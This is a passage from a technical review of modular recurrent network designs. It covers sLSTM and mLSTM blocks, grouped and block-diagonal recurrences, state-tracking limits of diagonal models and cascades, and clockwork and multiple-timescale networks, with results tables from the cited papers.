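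In language modeling, the sLSTM layers contributed little. Beck and colleagues compared networks made only of mLSTM blocks with networks in which one block in eight was an sLSTM. The mixed network was slightly better at about 160 million parameters, with a perplexity of 14.60 against 14.63, and slightly worse at 1.4 billion, with 9.00 against 8.89. The sLSTM mattered more on artificial tasks that require state tracking. A small network of sLSTM blocks learned to judge perfectly whether a symbol had appeared an even number of times, while one of mLSTM blocks scored close to chance.

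In *xLSTM 7B*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025) dropped the sLSTM from a language model with 7 billion parameters because mLSTM layers train faster. Each of the eight heads in an mLSTM layer of this model reads the whole input. Beck and colleagues also replaced the small block-diagonal input layers of the earlier mLSTM with full ones, which have more weights, because GPUs handle many small operations inefficiently.

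By 2025, the largest xLSTM model no longer used block-diagonal recurrence, but smaller models still used it in their sLSTM layers. In *A Large Recurrent Action Model*, Schmied, Adler and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 206 million parameters on robotics tasks and video games, and one of their two xLSTM versions included sLSTM blocks. Kraus and colleagues used only sLSTM blocks for forecasting.

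### Whether the blocks specialize

None of these papers tests whether the blocks do different jobs, since they report accuracy, speed and size for whole networks. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg assume, without checking, that parts of the input and the state form independent groups of features. Kraus and colleagues state that separate heads can specialize in patterns within their own sections of the input, and that having many heads was crucial for good forecasts. But they don't examine individual heads, and when they test parts of the model, they vary four other components, not the number of heads.

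There are reasons to doubt that heads in xLSTM-Mixer specialize by section. At each step the model reads a list of numbers that a full layer has produced by mixing a rough forecast for one measured quantity, so a head's section of the list does not correspond to any particular stretch of time. The model also processes the list a second time in reverse order, with the same weights, so the head that reads the first section must also handle the last.

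These designs don't assign a job to any block. All the blocks have the same size, update rule and training loss, and all of them update at every step. Swapping two blocks along with their weights and inputs leaves the network's output unchanged, so any difference between them must come from the random starting weights. Splitting the input doesn't necessarily make the blocks specialize, because the input to a language model's first layer is a learned list of numbers for each word, and training can put the same information into several slices. Even in Béna and Goodman's experiments, where the modules received different digits, they often did overlapping work.

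The shuffling experiment offers some indirect evidence that the groups did not learn unrelated functions. If they had, exchanging information should have helped very little, but it lowered perplexity by about four points. The groups may still have specialized, since parts with different functions can also benefit from communication. Removing one group at a time (ablation) would test this more directly.

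### Choosing the blocks

The number of groups is the easiest choice to test. Gao and colleagues tested different numbers on German-to-English translation, with shuffling throughout. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better).

| Groups | Parameters in the recurrent layers | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 million | 31.03 |
| 2 | 4.3 million | 31.08 |
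| 4 | 3.4 million | 30.96 |
| 8 | 3.0 million | 30.73 |
| 16 | 2.7 million | 30.35 |

Going from one group to two saved 1.7 million parameters without lowering translation quality. Going from eight to sixteen saved only 0.3 million and lowered translation quality by 0.38 points. On a summarization task, scores also held up until the step to sixteen groups. A model probably has too many groups when dividing it further saves few parameters and accuracy begins to fall.

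These networks used shuffling, so fully separate groups may reach that point sooner. If results improve a lot when the groups can mix, as on the Penn Treebank, that is another sign that the blocks are too small or too isolated for the task. Small blocks can also limit state tracking, even when accuracy on ordinary text looks fine.

Grouped and ungrouped networks are worth comparing at equal numbers of weights as well as at equal widths. Dividing the state into four groups leaves a quarter of the recurrent weights, so the state can be twice as wide without exceeding the original number. The extra width may make up for some of the missing connections.

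Hardware also affects the choice of block size. Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter (2024) wrote *FlashRNN*, software that runs LSTMs and GRUs with block-diagonal recurrence efficiently on GPUs. Because the heads never exchange states, different parts of the chip can each run one head without waiting for the others, and can keep that head's recurrent weights in fast memory. One version could train heads of at most 64 units on the GPU they tested. A published head size may therefore reflect a chip's memory size more than the structure of the task.

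A shared input requires more weights than a split one, but not much more time. *FlashRNN* found that applying full input weights to the whole sequence beforehand had only a marginal effect on running time. Splitting makes most sense when the parts of the input have known meanings, such as readings from different sensors. If the parts are arbitrary slices of a learned list, the analyst gains little from knowing which slice a module received.

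The last choice is where the modules mix, and here the designs differ most:

| Design | Each module reads | Mixing between steps | Mixing between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group LSTM | A slice of the input | Full projection | Full projection |
| Group network without shuffling | A slice | None | None |
| Group network with shuffling | A slice | Shuffle | Shuffle |
| sLSTM heads, as in the xLSTM diagram | A slice | None | Full layers |
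| mLSTM heads in xLSTM 7B | The whole input | None | Full layers |

Mixing only between layers is a reasonable compromise for someone who wants to analyze the network. Information from different modules can still combine before it reaches the output, and the analyst can trace a module's state to its own past and the input to its layer. In the upper layers, though, that input already contains contributions from every module below.

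## Checking that separate modules can compute the task

Cutting connections between modules makes some computations impossible, however the network is trained. The designer should therefore check that a divided network can represent the task before building it. This check is easiest for state-tracking tasks, because they can be described exactly.

### Parity and cups

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input. A turnstile is a simple example, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) define state tracking as simulating such a machine. After reading an input sequence of any length, the network must output the state the machine would be in.

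Most of the networks below use a linear update whose recurrent matrix depends on the input:

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t-1) + b(x_t)

Earlier work that Ebrahimi and Memisevic review found that linear networks cannot track states without this dependence.

In the parity task, the network reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. One unit is enough to do this. Its value starts at 1, and the network multiplies it by −1 at each 1 and by 1 at each 0. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, the unit takes the values −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final −1 means the number of 1s is odd.

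A unit limited to non-negative multipliers cannot do this. Suppose every input is 1, so each step applies the same update, h → a h + b, with a ≥ 0. A larger h then never gives a smaller result, so if the first step raises the value, no later step can lower it, even though the correct answer alternates. If a is below 1, the value also converges, and odd and even counts become indistinguishable. A unit with a = 1 and b = 1 could count the 1s instead, but the readout would then have to tell odd from even for arbitrarily large numbers.

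Mamba's multipliers are all positive, so by this argument it should fail, and Ebrahimi and Memisevic found that it did. They trained networks on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and tested them on sequences of 500. Mamba was almost perfect at the training lengths and at chance on the long sequences, whether it had one, two or four layers. A diagonal layer with multipliers of either sign was perfect on both.

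The three cups from the earlier example are harder to track, because the order of the swaps matters. Let three units mark the place of a ball, with (1, 0, 0) for first place. These matrices swap the first two cups and the last two:

```
       | 0 1 0 |           | 1 0 0 |
S12 =  | 1 0 0 |    S23 =  | 0 0 1 |
       | 0 0 1 |           | 0 1 0 |
```

A dense block of three units can represent both matrices, but a diagonal layer can't, because its multipliers give the same product in any order.

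The added term b doesn't help with shuffles. If a diagonal layer's updates rearrange a finite set of states, they leave the average of those states unchanged. If we measure the states from that average, every update is only a multiplication, so the order of the updates again makes no difference.

The cup matrices follow a general method from Terzić and colleagues, which assigns one unit to each state of the automaton. The matrix for an input has a single 1 in each column, in the row of the state that comes next. A block of N units can therefore simulate any automaton with N states. This is close to the minimum, since they also prove that for every N, some automaton with N states needs at least N − 1 units, provided that each state has a single encoding. The cups need only two units, because the three places can be the corners of a triangle and each swap can be a reflection of that triangle.

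### What stacking layers recovers

These limits apply to one layer. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) shows what a stack of diagonal layers can track when the inputs are reversible operations, such as shuffles. One layer can track them only if their order never matters. A stack of k layers can track a set of operations if and only if the set breaks down into k stages and order doesn't matter within each stage.

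The cups task can be computed in two stages. We number the places 0, 1 and 2 and use arithmetic modulo 3, so that −1 is the same as 2. Every swap then sends place x to c − x, where c is 1 for swapping places 0 and 1, 0 for places 1 and 2, and 2 for places 0 and 2. The first layer holds a sign s, which starts at +1 and flips at every swap, as in the parity task. The second layer holds a number y, which starts at the ball's initial place, and adds s × c to it at every swap, using the new sign. The ball is always at place s × y.

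| Swaps, with the ball starting at 0 | s | y | Place of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| then 1 and 2 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| | | | |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| then 0 and 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

Each layer's update is now diagonal. The first layer flips a sign, and the second can rotate a complex unit by 120 degrees for every 1 it adds. The order of the swaps matters only through the signal from the first layer to the second. This solution is awkward to analyze, though, because neither layer stores the ball's position, and removing the first layer ruins the answer.

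Such a solution is also hard to find by training. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* reports that multi-layer diagonal networks struggled to learn the shuffles of three items and the even shuffles of four (those made of an even number of swaps), although solutions exist for both.

For shuffles of five items, no such breakdown exists, so no fixed number of diagonal layers can track them at every length. In *Structured Linear CDEs*, Walker, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested networks on the 60 even shuffles of five items and counted how many layers each network needed to exceed 90% accuracy at each sequence length from 3 to 20. Mamba and the other diagonal networks needed more layers as the sequences grew. Block-diagonal and dense linear networks needed one layer at every length, as did the LSTM and the sLSTM.

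### Networks without loops between units

A stack of diagonal layers is one kind of cascade, a network whose units can be ordered so that each receives only the input, its own previous value and the values of units before it in the order. In *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, Knorozova and Ronca (2023) worked out what cascades can recognize when their units use tanh or a sign function.

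They state the result in terms of regular languages. A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if a finite automaton can decide which strings belong to it. The usual notation for regular languages includes a star, which means "repeat any number of times". A language is star-free if it can be written without the star, using only single symbols, "or", "not" and "followed by". "Strings that contain a 1" is star-free. So is "01 repeated any number of times", because it can also be described without repetition, as the strings that don't start with 1, don't end with 0, and contain neither 00 nor 11. "Strings with an even number of 1s" is not star-free, because an automaton has to count the 1s in a cycle (even, odd, even) to recognize it. The star-free languages are the regular languages that need no such counting.

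Knorozova and Ronca prove that cascades with positive recurrent weights recognize the star-free languages and no other regular ones.

The proof that cascades recognize all star-free languages uses single units as flip-flops, which store one bit that the input can set, reset or leave unchanged. The tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2, which keeps its sign when it has no input, can serve as one. An input of 3 pushes it to at least 0.76 from any previous value, and an input of −3 pushes it to −0.76 or below. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every automaton can be broken into a cascade of flip-flops and groups, where a group is a set of reversible operations, such as the ways to reorder a list. Automata for star-free languages need only the flip-flops.

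The other half of the proof extends the argument about parity. Under a constant input, the first unit's value moves in one direction, and it settles because tanh is bounded. The second unit receives settling inputs, so it settles too, as does each unit after it. An automaton that counts in cycles has to keep changing state under a repeated input, which a settled network cannot do.

Both conditions in the theorem matter. A single unit with a negative weight can flip at every step and so recognize the language of even-length strings, which is not star-free. If the network may contain loops, flip-flops alone can recognize every regular language. This is a good reason to use dense blocks, which allow loops inside each module but not between modules.

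The alternative is to keep the cascade and add units that implement groups. Knorozova and Ronca build one for parity by multiplying the unit's state by the input instead of adding the two, so that a negative input flips the state and a positive one preserves it. With enough kinds of group unit, a cascade could recognize every regular language, but they construct a group unit only for parity.

The question goes back to the 1990s. Fahlman's recurrent cascade correlation (1990) added units to a network one at a time, so earlier units never depended on later ones. Frasconi, Gori and Soda (1992) studied layered networks with only local feedback, which Knorozova and Ronca describe as a restricted kind of cascade. Giles and colleagues (1995) showed that recurrent cascade correlation with activation functions such as tanh cannot represent some regular languages.

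### Between diagonal and dense

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have looked for networks that can track complicated states and still train quickly. Walker and colleagues prove that block-diagonal linear networks can approximate the same functions as dense ones if the largest block grows without limit as the state grows. For any continuous function of the input sequence and any margin of error, the probability that a network with random recurrent weights has a linear readout accurate to within that margin approaches 1. Only one block has to grow, and the rest can be single units. The theorem describes only the limit, and Walker and colleagues leave open how large the block must be for a particular task.

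Merging two steps for parallel training takes far less computation with a block-diagonal recurrent matrix than with a dense one. With 128 units, it takes about 128 multiplications if the matrix is diagonal, 2,048 if it has blocks of four and 2.1 million if it is dense. The product of two block-diagonal matrices is also block-diagonal, so the reduction holds in every round of merging.

In practice, the gap can be smaller. On six collections of sensor and other time-series data, Walker and colleagues' block-diagonal network averaged 64.5% accuracy and took 55 seconds per thousand training steps. The dense network averaged 62.2% and took 87 seconds, and the diagonal network averaged 61.5% and took 7 seconds. These accuracies are close given how much the results varied between runs.

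*Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks* (Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger, 2026) isolates the effect of block size most clearly. Its block-diagonal linear recurrent unit (BD-LRU) computes every entry of each block from the current input. Large entries could make the state grow without bound, so the network rescales each row to make the absolute values of its recurrent entries and input gate add up to 1. The state can then never exceed the largest input it has received.

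BD-LRU was tested on shuffles of three, four and five items. At every step, it had to output the combined effect of all the shuffles so far. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of training sequences in brackets.

| Block size | 3 items (10,000) | 3 items (250) | 4 items (50,000) | 4 items (3,000) | 5 items (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 38 | 34 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 100 | 49 | 70 | 36 | 34 |
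| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43 | 48 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM | 100 | 32 | 100 | 37 | 100 |

With little data, the network needed exactly as many units per block as there were items. This fits the fact that its matrix entries are all positive. It can produce matrices of 0s and 1s like the ones for the cups, but not the more compact solution with reflections of a triangle, which requires negative entries. With more data, smaller blocks were sometimes enough, so the network must have learned some other solution that works at least for the lengths tested. On other synthetic tasks, Dubinin and colleagues found that a wider state did not make up for small blocks.

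Using blocks instead of single units slowed training modestly. In networks with about a million parameters, one training step on sequences of 4,096 items took 4.0 milliseconds with single units, 4.5 with blocks of four and 6.4 with blocks of eight, compared with 89 for an LSTM.

The difference hardly showed in language modeling. In networks of about 210 million parameters, perplexity on web text was 20.7 with single units, 19.8 with blocks of two and 20.5 with blocks of eight. Mamba2, a successor to Mamba that is also diagonal, reached 18.7, while the LSTM, which can track any of these states, did much worse, at 31.6. Dubinin and colleagues explain that predicting web text mostly depends on retrieving earlier material and seldom requires tracking a hidden state. Good perplexity is therefore not evidence that the blocks are large enough.

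Terzić and colleagues propose PD-SSM, a state space model whose recurrent matrix has one nonzero entry per column. Each unit therefore passes its value to a single unit, which the input selects. The network can follow the one-unit-per-state recipe exactly, and merging two steps takes about N multiplications for N units, as with a diagonal matrix. Selecting a unit is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation instead.

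Walker and colleagues, Terzić and colleagues, and Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *FLASH PD-SSM*, all used the same four tasks. They trained networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. The tasks are to follow steps around a ring of five places, determine whether the first and last symbols match, do arithmetic modulo 5, and compute parity. Scores are percentages, and every network except the random guesser had two layers.

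| Recurrence | Ring | First and last | Arithmetic | Parity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive diagonal (Mamba2) | 48 | 100 | 33 | 54 | 59 |
| Blocks of 4 | 100 | 86 | 54 | 95 | 84 |
| Single units and one block of 16 | 77 | 81 | 95 | 81 | 84 |
| One entry per column (PD-SSM) | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| One entry per column (FLASH PD-SSM) | 93 | 99 | 95 | 99 | 96 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
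| Random guessing | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 35 |

The two block-diagonal designs have the same average score but do well on different tasks. Blocks of four handled steps around a ring, where the order of the steps doesn't change the result. The block of 16 did much better on arithmetic, where order matters (adding 1 and then doubling gives a different result from doubling and then adding 1) and the network also has to store the pending operation. It did worse on the other tasks, with scores that varied widely between runs, so a large block that can represent a solution won't necessarily learn it.

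PD-SSM was originally too slow for large models because it built a full matrix at every step and then discarded most of it. Carzaniga and colleagues report that a Mamba2 of the same size ran more than 40 times faster. Their FLASH version instead picks a ready-made sparse matrix from a learned list. At up to 3 billion parameters, it trained at most 6% slower than DeltaNet, a widely used linear recurrent model, and sometimes faster. PD-SSM's units exchange values depending on the input, which is a drawback for an analyst because there are no fixed boundaries between them. But FLASH divides its state into heads, each with its own sparse matrices, so the heads can still serve as modules.

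Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed-Point RNNs*, give up the boundaries altogether. They obtain a dense network by running a diagonal one over the sequence repeatedly, each time mixing its previous output back into its input. If the output stops changing, the state satisfies

h_t = Λ h_(t-1) + Q B x_t + (I − Q) h_t

where Λ is diagonal, Q mixes the units and I is the identity matrix. Moving the last term to the left and multiplying by Q⁻¹ gives

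h_t = Q⁻¹Λ h_(t-1) + B x_t

which is a dense recurrence. Each pass is as easy to parallelize as an ordinary diagonal layer, but the passes have to run one after another. On the even shuffles of five items, with training sequences of length 16, allowing more passes let the network handle longer sequences. On arithmetic with brackets, it scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeltaNet scored 0.20, so the task remained largely unsolved.

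### The number format

What a network can compute also depends on how it stores numbers. For example, if the unit that adds 1 for every 1 it reads uses standard 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so the count stops at 16,777,216 and no longer tracks parity. In an integer format that wraps around from 255 to 0, the last binary digit keeps alternating with each 1.

*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) proves that a diagonal state space model with non-negative multipliers can count in cycles of every even length with unsigned integers, but of no even length in floating point.

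They also point out that rounding makes the order of operations matter. In 32-bit floating point, (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ is 0, while 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) is 1. Parallel training combines steps in a different order than step-by-step use does, so the two can produce different states. Proofs that assume unlimited precision can be even more misleading. Terzić and colleagues show that a single unit with unlimited precision could encode any automaton, but the readout would need an exponentially large lookup table.

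### Choosing the block size

The designer can start by listing the variables that the task requires the network to track, the values each can take and what each input does to them. For a single variable, the results above suggest these sizes:

| Effect of the inputs | Sufficient module | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set, reset or hold a bit | One unit with non-negative multipliers | Turnstile |
| Flip a bit | One unit with multipliers of either sign | Parity |
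| Move around a ring | Two units that rotate together | Day of the week |
| Anything else, with N states | A block of N units, sometimes N − 1 | Cups |

Variables that don't affect each other can have separate modules in the same layer. If variable A depends on variable B but not the reverse, B's module belongs in a lower layer than A's. If each depends on the other, they have to share a module, and a safe size is one unit for each combination of their values. For example, two such variables with four and five values may need 20 units.

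Many real tasks lack such a list, and even with one, training may not find the intended solution. The designer should therefore also train the network on short sequences and test it on much longer ones. Good results at the training length but poor results beyond it are the typical sign that a block is too small. Ebrahimi and Memisevic's experiments with randomly generated automata show this pattern. They trained their networks on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and scored them from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

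| Block size | 5 states, short | 5 states, length 500 | 10 states, short | 10 states, length 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Blocks with at least as many units as the automaton had states were perfect at both sequence lengths, for every random automaton in the experiment (up to 50 states). On the ten-state automata, blocks of eight units appeared perfect on the shorter sequences but made errors on the longer ones. All the networks had 256 units in total, so having 32 blocks of eight did not compensate for each block being too small.

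Failure on long sequences can have other causes. In the same experiments, an LSTM learned addition modulo 25 perfectly at the training lengths but fell to chance at length 500, even though its units were fully connected. A dense network trained on the same data is a useful control. If it also fails, the cause may be the training or the number format. If it succeeds, the designer can double the size of the blocks and, separately, double their number. If only the larger blocks help on long sequences, the original blocks were too small.

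## Giving modules different update rates

In the designs so far, all modules update at every step, so they differ only in their weights. A designer can also give modules different update rules by making some update less often than others. This should make their jobs harder to mix up, because the sum-and-difference trick from the first section works only when modules share a rule. Different rates also suit modules to different jobs. A slow module might hold information that changes slowly, such as the subject of a conversation, while a fast one handles the current word.

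Slow modules, however, were originally meant to give networks longer memories. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* (1995), El Hihi and Bengio proposed slow units as a remedy for vanishing gradients. When a unit updates only every tenth step, the gradient passing back through it is multiplied by a tenth as many factors. Such a unit can't record exactly when something happened, but El Hihi and Bengio assumed that exact timing seldom matters over long spans.

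One experiment compared networks with one, two, three, four and six timescales. Each network received one of two three-number patterns, followed by noise, and had to classify the pattern at the end of the sequence. On long sequences (up to 100 steps), networks with more timescales made fewer errors. Even the single-timescale network could represent a perfect solution for the training sequences, so slow units helped by making a solution easier to find.

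### The Clockwork RNN

Koutník, Greff and colleagues (2014), in *A Clockwork RNN*, turned the idea into a simple rule. They divided the state of an ordinary recurrent network into modules and gave each one an update period. A module updates only when its period divides the step number, and otherwise keeps its old state. Connections between modules run only from slower to faster ones. Module i, with period T_i, computes

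h_i,t = f(Σ_j W_ij h_j,t-1 + U_i x_t) if T_i divides t, and h_i,t = h_i,t-1 otherwise

The sum covers module i itself and every slower module. With periods of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the recurrent matrix has this form, where each entry is a block of weights:

```
to period 1  | W11  W12  W13  W14 |
to period 2  |  0   W22  W23  W24 |
to period 4  |  0    0   W33  W34 |
to period 8  |  0    0    0   W44 |
```

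At step 6, the modules with periods 1 and 2 update, because 6 is divisible by 1 and 2 but not by 4 or 8. The period-1 module combines the current input with the previous states of all four modules. The period-2 module combines the input with its own previous state and those of the two slower modules. The period-4 module keeps the state it computed at step 4. The period-8 module still has its starting state, because it does not update until step 8.

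On average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 of the four modules update at each step. The matrix has 10 blocks instead of the usual 16, and an average step uses 6.125 of the 10.

The gradient passes unchanged through steps at which a module doesn't update. Suppose each update multiplies the gradient by 0.9. After 320 steps, practically none of it is left in a module that updates every step, but a module that updates every 64 steps has updated only five times and keeps 59%.

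Because the coupling is one-way, the slowest module's state doesn't depend on the other modules, while the fastest module's state depends on all of them. Removing the period-1 module therefore leaves the states of the other three unchanged, provided the output doesn't feed back into the input, but removing the period-8 module can change the states of all the others.

Slow modules also receive only a sparse sample of the input, rather than a summary of all of it. The period-8 module reads the input only at steps 8, 16, 24 and so on. It never reads a faster module, so inputs at the steps in between can't reach it. With these four periods, inputs at odd steps reach only the period-1 module, which must preserve them even though it updates at every step.

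### Results from 2014

Koutník and colleagues compared clockwork networks with plain recurrent networks and LSTMs that had about the same number of parameters. In one task, the network received no input and had to reproduce 320 samples of recorded music, about seven milliseconds of sound. In another, it had to identify 25 spoken words, which fell into groups with similar endings, such as "making" and "walking", so it had to remember how each word began. In the third, it had to transcribe handwriting from pen movements. The table gives average results for the largest networks.

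| Task | Plain network | LSTM | Clockwork network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, normalized squared error | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| Spoken words, error | 66.8% | 34.2% | 16.8% |
| Handwriting, character error | 47.5% | 19.2% | 39.5% |

The music task favors the design because the correct output depends only on the step number, and the pattern of updates already carries information about that number. The spoken-word result is more impressive, although the test set had only 50 recordings.

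On handwriting, which had far more data, the LSTM made half as many errors as the clockwork network. The plain network also beat the clockwork network at both smaller sizes, with errors of 52.8% against 67.2% at 10,000 parameters and 43.4% against 46.5% at 50,000. These averages are rough, because Koutník and colleagues trained each network only three times and left out runs that got stuck early in a poor solution.

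### Other ways to couple fast and slow modules

Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Human Identity from Motion Patterns*, tried to identify smartphone users by how they moved their phones, and found two faults in the clockwork design. Slow modules respond late to changes in the input, so their states are often out of date. The network's response to a movement also depends on the step at which the movement begins, because different modules update at different steps.

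To demonstrate the second fault, they fed movement recordings to small networks with random weights, delayed each recording by 0 to 127 steps, and realigned the resulting states. The plain recurrent network's states coincided almost everywhere, but the clockwork network's states varied greatly with the delay.

The dense clockwork network updates every module at every step but computes the states of slow modules from further back in time. A module with a period of 4 computes its state at step 10 from the states at step 6, its state at step 11 from those at step 7, and so on. It therefore runs four interleaved copies of the original module, all with the same weights. The design removes the dependence on starting time without adding weights, but it loses the savings in computation and needs extra memory for past states. To replace this module's state with one from another input, an analyst has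 to replace its last four states, because each affects a later state.

The gain in accuracy was small. Neverova and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right phone was among the network's top 29 guesses out of 587. The dense version scored 69.4%, the LSTM 68.9%, the original clockwork network 68.8% and a plain recurrent network 64.6%.

Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2015), in *Gated Feedback Recurrent Neural Networks*, dropped fixed periods altogether. Their modules are the layers of a stacked network, and each layer receives the previous states of all layers, above and below. A gate, which the network computes from the layer's current input and all the previous states, scales the signal from one layer to another. For tanh units, layer j computes

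h_j,t = tanh(W_j h_(j-1),t + Σ_i g_ij U_ij h_i,t-1)

where g_ij is the gate on the connection from layer i to layer j, and the lowest layer receives x_t in place of a layer below.

On Wikipedia text, gated feedback improved a stacked LSTM's score from 1.868 to 1.842 bits per character. With all the gates fixed at 1, the score was 1.854, so about half of the improvement came from the additional connections and half from gating them. With tanh units, gated feedback worsened the score from 1.892 to 1.949. Chung and colleagues suggest that the gates let different layers work at different timescales, but they did not measure how fast each layer's state changed. In *From Bayesian Sparsity to Gated Recurrent Nets*, He, Xin and Wipf (2017) used gated feedback in a network that imitates an algorithm with nested loops, because they wanted the switching between loops to be more flexible than a fixed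 schedule.

Another option is to let every unit update at every step but make some of them change slowly. Yamashita and Tani did this in 2008 with their multiple-timescale recurrent network, which they trained to control a humanoid robot. They reported that fast units encoded individual movements and slow units encoded sequences of movements. In a common version of the update,

h_t = (1 − α) h_(t-1) + α f(W h_(t-1) + U x_t)

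A unit with α = 1 is an ordinary one, and a unit with α = 0.1 moves only a tenth of the way toward its newly computed value at each step. Unlike a clockwork module, the slower unit still reads its input at every step. Suppose a unit with α = 0.1 and a ReLU function receives a signal of 1 at step 3 and no other input. Its value is 0.1 at step 3 and still 0.059 at step 8. A clockwork module with a period of 8 has no trace of the signal at step 8 because it doesn't update at step 3.

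### Whether slow modules hold slow information

Koutník and colleagues state that the slow modules of a clockwork network hold long-term information, but left the analysis of the network's internal states to future work. *Bayesian Inference Is Facilitated by Modular Neural Networks with Different Time Scales* (Ichikawa and Kaneko, 2022) most directly tests whether a module's timescale determines what information it holds.

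They gave a network noisy readings and trained it to estimate the true values behind them. The true values came from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean and spread changed at random, with a 3% chance at each step. A good estimate combines the current reading with what recent readings reveal about the distribution, which statisticians call the prior:

estimate = (σ_g² × reading + σ_s² × μ_g) / (σ_g² + σ_s²)

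Here μ_g and σ_g are the mean and spread of the distribution and σ_s is the spread of the noise. If the mean is 0 and the two spreads are equal, the best estimate for a reading of 1 is 0.5. The prior changes far more slowly than the readings, so a slow module should hold it.

The network had a main module of 150 units, which received the input and produced the output, and a second module of 50 units, which exchanged signals only with the main one. Ichikawa and Kaneko kept α at 1 in the main module and trained networks with values from 1 to 0.01 in the second. They then recorded each module's state under many priors and tested each module with a technique called patching. To test the second module, they kept the main module in a state from one fixed prior, inserted the second module's states from all the other priors, and measured how much the output varied. They tested the main module the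 same way.

When both modules ran at the same speed, their states affected the output about equally. When the second module's α was between 0.1 and 0.5, its state affected the output much more than the main module's did, so it held most of the information about the prior. At 0.01, the main module's contribution was large again, probably because the second module was too slow to follow the changes. All these networks had the same wiring, so the difference in speed must have made the modules specialize. Estimates were also most accurate when α was 0.1 or 0.2. Making both modules slow gave worse estimates than leaving both fast.

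Ichikawa and Kaneko also trained a linear probe, a simple model, to predict the spread of the prior from the second module's state. The probe explained 68% of the variation when α was 0.1 and none when α was 1.

In another experiment, they removed the division into modules and let training adjust α for each of 80 units, starting from values around 0.5. The units separated into one group with α near 1 and another with α near 0.1. The slow group again held the prior, and the input and output connected mainly to the fast group. The first layers of the trained IndRNNs from the earlier section had similarly developed recurrent weights near 0 and near 1.

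These results are good evidence that a module's speed can determine what it represents, but only when that speed suits how fast something in the task changes. They also don't carry over directly to the clockwork network, because Ichikawa and Kaneko's slow module received all its information from the fast one, through the kind of connection that the clockwork design leaves out.

In the state space model that Lu and colleagues examined in 2025, a unit's timescale helped predict how much the network depended on it but did not give it a fixed role.

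### Events at irregular times

Fixed periods suit tasks where a module can wait for its next update. In *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021) tested clockwork networks on a task where important changes can come at any step. A simulated agent moves around a room. Once it reaches a terminal, its movements also control a robot in another room. The network has to predict the positions of the agent and the robot for 50 steps, but its input doesn't include whether the agent is controlling the robot.

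In the training data, the agent's actions grew steadily larger, a pattern unrelated to how the terminal works. Gumbsch and colleagues tested the networks on more data with this pattern and on data without it. The clockwork network had periods of 1, 4 and 8. The table gives the average prediction error.

| Network | Same pattern | Without the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwork | 0.00056 | 0.0331 |
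| Plain recurrent | 0.00064 | 0.0062 |
| GRU | 0.00030 | 0.0118 |
| LSTM | 0.00018 | 0.0173 |
| GateL0RD | 0.00015 | 0.0011 |

The clockwork network did slightly better than the plain network on familiar data, but its error was more than five times the plain network's when the pattern was gone. Gumbsch and colleagues conclude that the clockwork network overfitted more drastically than the others, though the LSTM's error grew by a larger factor (96, against 59 for the clockwork network).

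They did not test why the clockwork network failed, but its update rule suggests two reasons. If the agent reaches the terminal at step 13, the slower modules next read the input at step 16, when the agent may have moved on. Their updates also depend on the step number, which may make the network particularly likely to learn a false connection between time and the size of actions.

The best network in the table, GateL0RD, was designed by Gumbsch and colleagues and has no update schedule. Its gates can close completely, leaving a unit's value unchanged, and training penalizes every change. In this task, a gate opened in 98% of cases when the agent gained control of the robot but at only 9% of other steps. One unit appeared to record whether the robot was under control, which makes the network's state unusually easy to interpret. The penalty is less suitable for quantities that change continuously.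 GateL0RD predicted slightly better without the penalty when a simulated robot arm moved objects in many different ways. Some models that process text similarly learn where their slower parts should update.

### Choosing periods and connections

The longest period should be shorter than the sequences, or the slowest module will never update. Koutník and colleagues used periods up to 256 for the 320-step music task and up to 64 for spoken words. If periods double from one module to the next, reaching 256 takes nine modules, so even the largest network in the music task, with 40 units, had only four or five units per module. Small modules limit state tracking, as the previous section explained. The slow modules in a clockwork network also skip inputs, so a variable that can change with any input, such as the position of a ball under shuffled cups, has to be in the period-1 module, which must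 be large enough to track it alone.

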